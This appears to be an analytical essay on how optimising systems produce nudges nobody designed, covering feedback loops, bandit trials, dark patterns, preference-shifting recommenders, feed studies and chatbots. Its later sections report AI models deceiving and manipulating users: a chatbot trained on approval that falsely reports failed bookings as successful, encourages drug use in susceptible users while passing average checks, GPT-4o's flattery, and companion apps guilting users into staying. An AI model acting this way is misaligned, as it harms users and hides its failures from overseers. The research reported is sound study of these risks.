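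For example, suppose drivers avoid a road whenever a traffic app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, so no jam forms. If the app gives a lower figure, they all take the road and it jams. An app that retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would alternate forever between predicting a jam and predicting none.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of stability to mixtures of models, and its result holds no matter how the models affect behaviour. In the traffic example, an app could alternate between predictions just below and just above 50%. This mixture is nearly stable, because no single prediction would have fitted the resulting mix of jammed and clear days much better.

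Even if we know that a system will become stable, predicting where it will end up requires knowing D(θ) for models that nobody has used yet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies such problems by how much information is available about D(θ). A trial of a fixed letter avoids the difficulty, because it measures people's behaviour under the same design that the city will keep using. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same behaviour, which isn't true of people who tire of messages or change their tastes.

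### Trials that don't replicate

Feedback also makes it harder to learn from an adaptive system's records. Suppose a nudge has a true response rate of 10% and an app tries it on 100 people. The nudge gets either 14 responses or 6, with equal probability. If it gets 14, the app shows it to another 900 people, who respond at the true rate, and the final estimate is 10.4%. If it gets 6, the app drops it and the estimate stays at 6%. These two estimates average 8.2%, so the records underestimate the response rate on average.

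Standard measures of uncertainty can also be inaccurate. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that intervals calculated in the usual way can contain it less often when two options are equally good and the algorithm is Thompson sampling or another common method. In that case, the algorithm may favour one option in one trial and the other in the next, even if the trials are very large. They propose comparing the options separately within each batch of decisions that the algorithm makes between updates, then combining the results.

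*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) gives some observations more weight than others, based on how likely the algorithm was to choose each option. A company that didn't record those probabilities would struggle to use this method. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides valid confidence intervals for algorithms whose choices also depend on the person's situation.

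These methods help researchers analyse one trial, but a repeat might turn out differently. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) simulated the same trial 500 times, with 100,000 people in each. The treatment had no effect at the first decision and worsened the outcome by 0.25 standard deviations at the second, as might happen if people became tired of messages. The algorithm assumed that the effect never changed.

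Sending a message and sending nothing are tied after the first decision, so chance determines which looks better. If an algorithm then follows the apparent winner 95% of the time, about half of the trials will send messages to 95% of people at the second decision, and the other half will send them to 5%. The average loss over the two decisions is about 0.119 standard deviations in the first group of trials and 0.006 in the second. Enrolling more people doesn't make the outcome more predictable, because one of the two tied options will still look slightly better by chance.

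Zhang and colleagues also simulated an algorithm whose formula was too simple to capture how people responded. The estimated effects varied about as much between trials of a million people as between trials of 100,000. The researchers proved that the estimate would be clearly positive in some trials and clearly negative in others, however large the trials were.

A trial like PEARL, whose algorithm pooled data from thousands of people, observes only one run of the learning process, no matter how many people take part. Its standard errors reflect differences between people, but not how differently the algorithm might have learned from another group. Google ran PEARL only once, so nobody knows whether a different group would have changed the results much.

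Designers can avoid some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm replicable if, as the number of people grows, repeated trials produce almost the same policy. Boltzmann sampling is generally replicable because it raises an option's probability gradually as the option's estimated advantage grows. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, uses a modified form of Thompson sampling that is also replicable.

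### Fixed nudges are hard to forecast too

Experts are also poor at predicting which fixed nudge will work best. The behavioural scientist Katy Milkman has led several megastudies, which test many interventions on the same population at once. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) tested 54 four-week exercise programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful offered a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. Independent forecasters failed to predict which programmes would work best.

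Rewards aren't nudges in the strict sense, but a later megastudy of text messages had a similar result. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), Milkman and colleagues tested 22 sets of texts about flu vaccination on Walmart pharmacy customers. The texts raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople had expected the most effective set, which told people twice that a flu shot was "waiting for you", to do best.

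Forecasters can do better when predicting the average effect of nudges, as practitioners did in DellaVigna and Linos's study of nudge units. Picking the most effective message from a list is harder because the differences in effect are often small.

The megastudies show that psychological theory is a poor guide to the effect of an untested nudge, whether a person or an algorithm selects it. After a trial, however, the effect of a fixed nudge is easier to predict than that of an adaptive one. A pharmacy can send the winning text again next autumn and expect a roughly similar result, because the text will be the same even though people and circumstances may have changed. An algorithm that found the same text and kept learning might by then have replaced it with a message that nobody had compared with a control group.

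### When adapting makes outcomes more predictable

Constant correction can keep a target metric steady. A thermostat, for example, makes a room's temperature easy to predict, even though the amount of fuel the heater uses varies with the weather.

The same can happen in the earlier example of an exercise app, where 60% of users respond best to planning prompts and 40% to social comparisons. Suppose these proportions are reversed a year later. The response rate for a fixed planning prompt would fall from 9.2% to 7.8%. If a system matched everyone correctly, its response rate would only change from 13.2% to 13.8%, but it would now send most people social comparisons instead of planning prompts. Its response rate would therefore be more predictable than the fixed prompt's, even though its messages would be less predictable.

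People who design fixed nudges also make corrections. Mills notes that choice architects often reconsider their approach when a nudge fails. An adaptive algorithm makes corrections faster and without anyone deciding to, but only for what it measures.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that algorithms set to maximise clicks can also make people more predictable, because it is easier to find things that users with predictable preferences will click on. The video app shows how making users more predictable could reduce a model's error. At the stable point, where sports fans watch 75% of match clips, the model's average squared error is 0.1875. A model that predicted 83.3% would promote the clips so heavily that fans watched 76.7% of them. Its prediction would be too high, but its average squared error would fall to 0.1833, because behaviour becomes less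 uncertain as its probability approaches 100%.

Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this model, because retraining treats the data from the last model as given. An algorithm that accounted for its own influence on users could find it. This possibility is theoretical and doesn't show that actual feeds make people more predictable.

Russell's claim is compatible with Ganapini's, because a feed could make its users' clicks easier for the company to predict while making its own selections and their side effects harder for everyone else to predict. A trial remains a reliable guide for less time when the policy keeps changing, especially to the nudges people will receive and to effects the system doesn't measure. This claim is more defensible than the broader one that adaptive nudging is unpredictable. An operator can recover much of a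 fixed nudge's predictability by freezing the policy after a trial and using only messages that staff have read, but the system then stops learning.

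## How can optimisation produce nudges that nobody designed?

A system that keeps whatever raises its target metric can produce a nudge that nobody designed if something that raises the metric also exploits a cognitive bias. For example, a news app set to increase clicks may learn to put alarming headlines at the top of the screen, even though nobody at the company told it to. The algorithm can do this without a model of psychology, as long as some of the available headlines are alarming and people click on them more. Over time, the same process can also shift people's tastes towards those that are easier to satisfy.

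### A/B tests and dark patterns

In an A/B test, a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and keeps the version that scores better. Large online services often run dozens of these tests at once. In 2009 Douglas Bowman, a former senior designer at Google, complained that a team there couldn't choose between two blues and was testing 41 shades. Each test is a randomised trial, like a city's trial of a letter, but few companies ask why a version won.

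Some dark patterns are deliberate. A shop that displays a fake countdown timer means to mislead its customers, and uses A/B tests only to find the countdown that hurries them without causing panic. But testing can also produce a dark pattern that nobody wanted. Suppose a search site tries a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements:

| Label | Searchers who click an ad knowingly | Searchers who click it by mistake | Total clicks |
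|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.0% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Smaller | 2.9% | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The site records only total clicks, so it chooses the smaller ad label. Fewer people now click on purpose, and the whole gain comes from people who mistake the ad for an ordinary search result. The designer may have shrunk the label only to make the page tidier.

The next test starts from the smaller label. If ten tests in a row each lead to a label 10% smaller than the last, the final one will be about a third of its original size, even though nobody proposed a label that small. The company could also measure how many people still use the site months later, since people who feel tricked may leave. But a loss of trust is hard to measure and may not appear until after the test ends.

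A contextual bandit continuously compares designs and can find a different winner for each type of user. Staff may then never see a winning design or ask why it won.

### When behaviour and considered preferences differ

Companies often treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

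In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's judgement counts as what the user really wants. The user looks at one item after another, and four numbers determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the considered side.
- **W** is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the considered side wants more.
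- **p** is the probability that an item triggers an impulse to see another, which the researchers call "moreishness".

While the considered side wants more, each item has a net value of v − W. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, items have no value to the user, who nevertheless carries on until one fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Therefore:

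Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes visits longer and less valuable. If the expected value is negative, the user stays away. Suppose v = 1.3, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform can change only p:

| Moreishness, p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
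| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only moreishness, the longest visits are always worth nothing to the user. The platform would see visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly went "cold turkey".

Visit length doesn't show whether users benefit. If the platform instead found content that the considered side wanted more of, raising q to about 0.92 and keeping p at zero, visits would also last 13 items but would be worth 3.9 to the user.

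Moreish content can also be good for users. Suppose it is more enjoyable, so that v = 1.3 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then rises from 3 to a peak of 4 when p is 0.5 and visits last 11 items. As p rises further, visits grow to about 16.5 items and their value falls to zero. A platform that maximised the length of visits would help its users at first, but would then lengthen visits far beyond what is best for them.

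The model assumes that people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate their impulses might keep coming back even when it leaves them worse off, so the model may be too optimistic. A real platform would also be unlikely to see a sudden collapse, because its users would reach their limits at different times. But the model shows that the problem can arise without greed, since a company that cared only about its users could make the same mistake if it judged their happiness by their behaviour.

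### Changing what people want

The users in this model have fixed tastes, but an optimiser may also gain by changing people's tastes. Suppose a feed can show varied or sensational items. A person clicks on each varied item with probability 0.3. They click on the first sensational item they see with probability 0.2, and on each later one with probability 0.5.

| Number of steps | Expected clicks on varied items | Expected clicks on sensational items |
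|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

An optimiser that counts only the next click shows a varied item. One that counts clicks over the next three steps shows sensational items, because it loses 0.1 expected clicks at the first step and gains 0.2 at each of the next two. If the feed continues indefinitely, the optimiser chooses sensational items whenever the discount factor for later clicks is above one-third. The system then shifts users' preferences, although the company asked only for clicks.

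In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result. They use θ for a person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the reward as someone in that state would judge it. A recommender that maximises total clicks is in effect maximising the sum of R_θₜ, where θₜ is the person's state at time t. It therefore counts satisfying a taste it created as much as satisfying one the person already had.

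Their theorem covers cases where a person has two possible states of mind and a particular action irreversibly moves them from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The feed meets the reward condition because, in the long run, it averages 0.5 clicks per step with the change and 0.3 without it.

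Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it raises the optimiser's reward immediately. Suppose people click on a misleading headline with probability 0.5, but then distrust the feed and click on each later item with probability 0.1. An optimiser that counts only the next click shows the headline. Over three steps, starting with the headline produces 0.7 expected clicks, compared with 0.9 for varied items, so an optimiser that always plans three steps ahead keeps postponing the headline. As Carroll and colleagues note, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of unwanted influence and introduce another.

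Another possible solution is to judge every item by the person's original tastes. Three sensational items would then score only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the optimiser would show varied ones. But if the person already liked sensational items when the system started, three of them would score 1.5. The system would keep showing them even if the person later lost interest, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

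In a comparison of eight objectives of this kind, each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious lets the system influence a person only if every possible version of that person would be at least as satisfied as without the system. In the feed example, this rule would not allow the switch to sensational items, because the person's original self would object to them, even though the later self would want them.

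The mathematics alone can't show which preference shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. For example, the probabilities for sensational items could equally describe someone who finds opera dull at first but grows to love it.

### What simulated recommenders learn

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They distinguish between a system that could learn to do this and one that does. To identify the second kind, they compare the system's policy with the one that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in any situation, the system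 is exploiting user tampering.

In the feed example, if seeing a sensational item didn't change a person's tastes, the click probability would stay at 0.2 and the three-step optimiser would show only varied items. It shows sensational ones instead, so it is exploiting user tampering. Because this test doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, it is useful for studying nudges that nobody designed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that made 30 political recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to exploit this with every type of user except centrists. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their preferences. It then showed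 them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before benefiting from their stronger preference for left-wing ones.

This earned more clicks overall because the later gains outweighed the early losses. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lost 0.3 expected clicks. If the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose to 75%, the maximum the simulation allowed, each later left-wing article would earn 0.35 more expected clicks than at the start. The algorithm had no concept of polarisation and learned only which sequences of recommendations earned the most clicks.

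In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared simulated recommenders that planned ahead with ones that didn't. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
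|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but only because it had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. What they chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by almost a third.

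Both simulations included psychological assumptions that made influencing users advantageous to the system. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which gave the system an incentive to move people towards those tastes. The simulations therefore show that ordinary algorithms can find such a strategy if one exists, but only evidence from deployed systems can show whether they do so with real people.

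### Why short-sighted algorithms can do the same

Restricting an algorithm to considering only the next click can fail to prevent preference shifts, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The researchers call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the algorithm doesn't act on it. A change in the training method can lead the algorithm to act on it, even if the metric stays the same.

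They tested this with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 points per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like showing a sensational item, because it loses a little now and gains more later. A learner that considers only its immediate reward should defect, and such learners nearly always did when trained in the ordinary way.

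Krueger and colleagues then trained many of these learners at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate got better results, so they were copied.

People can do the same when they choose between algorithms. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its feed, all designed to maximise the next click. Nine show varied items, but an odd setting makes the tenth show sensational ones. After one step, the tenth has 0.2 expected clicks and the others have 0.3 each. After three steps, the tenth leads by 1.2 to 0.9 because it has changed people's tastes. If staff wait until then to compare totals, they adopt the tenth version for everyone, even though none of the algorithms planned ahead.

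Selecting more often doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the game, some agents cooperated even when the researchers selected among them after every step. The likely reason is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it is already benefiting from that earlier cooperation. The feed has the same problem if each version keeps its own users. After a few weeks, users of the sensational version have acquired a taste for sensational items, so even a one-day comparison would favour that version, with 0.5 clicks per item against 0.3 for the others.

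A short-sighted algorithm may not need an outside selection process. Krueger and colleagues also tested a learner that considered only its immediate reward but chose at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In the feed example, showing one sensational item as exploration would raise that person's chance of clicking on the next one to 0.5. Once the algorithm had learned this, showing sensational items would be the best choice even for the next click alone.

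The researchers also simulated a news site where recommendations affected users' interests and whether they kept using the site. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and sped up changes in the audience. Typically, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps.

Losing users can make a metric look better even if nobody's tastes change. If half of a site's users click on 50% of items and the other half click on 10%, the average is 30%. If the second half leaves, the average rises to 50%, although the site is no better for those who stay.

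Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it had made. This largely worked in the simple games but not on the simulated news site.

### Does a nudge need someone who intends it?

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge doesn't mention intention, so an accidental arrangement can be a nudge. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, give the example of a pub where more customers choose lager because it is at eye level, whether or not the owner thought about where to put it. Jesse and Jannach also judge by function, counting a recommender's list as a nudge because it "at least implicitly" uses known nudging techniques.

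Other definitions seem to require a purpose. Jesse and Jannach quote one that describes digital nudging as the use of design elements "to guide people's behavior", which suggests that someone is doing the guiding. Mills and Sætra say that choice architects intentionally try to influence people, and that every conscious nudge they know of was meant to achieve some objective.

One reason to require intention is that the concept of a nudge may otherwise become too broad. In the Pondering AI interview, Ganapini suggests that even the sugar in soft drinks is "a form of nudging, in a sense". But a functional definition can exclude sugar, because it is part of the product rather than the way a shop presents it, and so isn't choice architecture.

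The argument for requiring intention is stronger for manipulation. Nys and Engelen point out that people who yawn make others yawn without manipulating them. They conclude that manipulation requires someone who intends to steer another person towards an end. Ganapini uses "AI manipulation" as a synonym for AI nudging, but Nys and Engelen would accept that name only if someone had a purpose in using the system.

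Someone usually does design the nudges that optimisation produces. Mills and Sætra reply to the claim that nobody intended an AI system's nudges by arguing that people chose its objective, such as profit in their restaurant example. They add that nudging has always been indirect, because a choice architect works through a form or a poster and rarely deals with the person making the choice. Nys and Engelen similarly treat commercial websites as tools, and ask what the company intends, not whether the software has intentions.

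This reply shows that the company intended the goal, but not that it intended the means. A company that tells a system to maximise clicks may not want people to mistake ads for search results or develop a taste for sensational news. Whoever designs a fixed nudge usually intends the means as well as the goal, because they write the letter or set the default for its expected effect. Whether a company is to blame for means it didn't choose, and whether the law requires intent, are separate questions from what counts as a nudge.

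A nudge is better defined by its function than by its designer's intention. If intention were necessary, the same small label could be a nudge on one website and not on another, even though visitors to both sites responded in the same way. An undesigned nudge can also affect behaviour predictably, as the definition requires. An optimiser keeps a feature because people respond to it reliably, even if nobody could have said beforehand which feature it would be.

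Intentions can also change after a system goes into use. The search site's designers may not have known at first why the smaller label performed better. If they later find out that people are mistaking ads for search results and keep the label anyway, the nudge becomes intentional.

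## Do deployed systems nudge people without anyone intending it?

Some deployed systems probably nudge people without anyone intending it, but this is hard to prove. An investigator has to show that the system influenced people, that optimisation produced the influence, and that nobody intended it. Most studies of feeds and chatbots show only one or two of these. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

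### What Twitter's ranking selected

In early 2023, Twitter users could choose between a ranked timeline and one that showed the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. The ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from each timeline for 806 American users. They then mixed each user's tweets together and asked the user about every one.

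| Measure | Ranked timeline compared with date order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

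Twitter's ranking showed people angrier political tweets that they said they wanted less. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this gap between behaviour and considered preferences in theory.

Each user's two timelines came from the same moment, so the extra anger must come from how the ranked one was put together. It is less certain that ranking for engagement caused it, because the ranked timeline could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow.

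Milli and colleagues partly addressed this by re-ranking each user's roughly 20 tweets according to which ones the user wanted to see. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the opposing side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the opposing side stayed about the same, so people seem to want some of it even on reflection.

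The audit measured feelings about single tweets, not lasting attitudes. It also can't show what Twitter's staff expected. The researchers had predicted that the ranked timeline would make readers less angry, because companies test whether rankings bring users back. Readers felt angrier instead, which suggests that the outcome wasn't obvious to outsiders.

### Does changing a feed change attitudes?

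During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with date order. They detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Related experiments that showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on these attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the ranked or the date-order feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used date order, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared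 with 20% of those who stayed on date order. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and those activists' posts would still appear if people later went back to date order. A study that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss influence that has already happened. However, only 24% of participants had started on date order, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't record. Neither switching the ranked feed on nor switching it off significantly affected polarisation.

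The study by Gauthier and colleagues is good evidence that a deployed ranking algorithm influenced people, but not that engagement was the reason or that nobody intended it. The ranked feed was 20% more likely than a chronological feed to show conservative posts and only 3% more likely to show liberal ones. It also favoured posts with many more likes. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. An earlier study they cite found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, so Elon Musk's later purchase of the company can't be the whole explanation.

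Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. People who saw 91% fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw 23% more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. Both results were only just statistically significant.

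An exploratory finding from the same experiment weakens the case that optimising for engagement promotes hostile posts. The hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts got more than other posts. Maximising engagement would therefore favour political posts, but not obviously hostile ones over moderate ones. Milli and colleagues' audit did find more hostility in the posts Twitter selected, but it took place a year earlier, possibly with a different algorithm.

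The largest of these experiments found even smaller effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people. The algorithms promoted constructive posts, added reliable news, or showed posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar or smaller amounts. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so changing people's feeds on all their devices might have larger effects.

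Both extension experiments show that the order of a feed can influence people slightly. But the researchers chose which posts to move and intended the effect, so the experiments don't test whether a company's algorithm has the same effect by accident.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Language models offer a cleaner test of optimisation, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

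Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and it learned to encourage these temptations in users who rewarded it for doing so. In another, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned an error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

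The therapy chatbot also learned to behave differently with different people. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave such encouragement to them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. A made-up example shows why this pays:

| Reply | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 80% | 30% |
| Harmful encouragement | 10% | 90% |

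Giving everyone honest advice gets 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% approval. Giving each group the reply it prefers gets 80.2%. The gain is small, but an algorithm that optimizes only for approval will still tailor its replies if it can tell the groups apart. Matching messages to people in the same way makes an exercise app more effective.

A check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering the training data didn't reliably help. When another model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling.

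The experiments are strong evidence that optimisation can produce manipulation nobody asked for, because the chatbot was rewarded only for users' approval. They are weaker evidence about real products, because Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward it. No real person took part, so the experiments can't show that anyone would have acted on the chatbot's advice.

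### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Something similar happened a few months later to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

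The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI didn't give figures for the effect of each change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and found a similar explanation. Staff who examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

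Four employees told the newspaper that in the A/B test before the release, users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The test was a randomised comparison of real behaviour, but the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations. Later experiments support the idea that flattery itself influences people. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people exposed to a flattering AI became less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. They also said they were more likely to use it again, so a company that measures return visits has a reason to keep the flattery.

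Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The cases show how serious the harm might be, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many of them were caused by flattery.

OpenAI said the flattery was unintended, and there is good reason to believe this about the training. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. The claim less clearly applies to the decision to release the update. OpenAI admits that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because users in the A/B test liked it.

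The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag flattery. Employees told the *New York Times* that before the public release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI's next decisions are harder to call accidental. It went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Any remaining flattery was therefore a known side effect. In August, OpenAI released a less flattering model, GPT-5. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that this safer version wasn't connecting with users,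 and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for tactics such as guilt, pleading or hinting at a secret.

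| App | Share of replies that were manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a well-being app, lowers it to 31.2%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the goodbye came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls the farewells "real". The replies came from the actual apps, so the audit is sound evidence of how they respond to a short chat, but it doesn't show how often they respond this way to regular users.

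To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built a chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one modelled on the apps' tactics.

| Chatbot's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
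| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. The extra time was short, though, and the participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the experiment told them to. People who have their own reasons to leave may be harder to delay.

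In a further experiment with 1,137 adults, pleading and physical restraint made people more inclined to stop using the app, but the most effective tactic, promising one more thing, did not. A company that judged replies by time spent and cancellations would therefore probably keep that tactic, even if nobody there thought of it as manipulation.

That is only one possible origin. Developers may have told the chatbots to discourage people from leaving, or the models may have learned clinginess from their training text. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from them. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without clinging, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to reveal the cause. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises and whether designers know about it.

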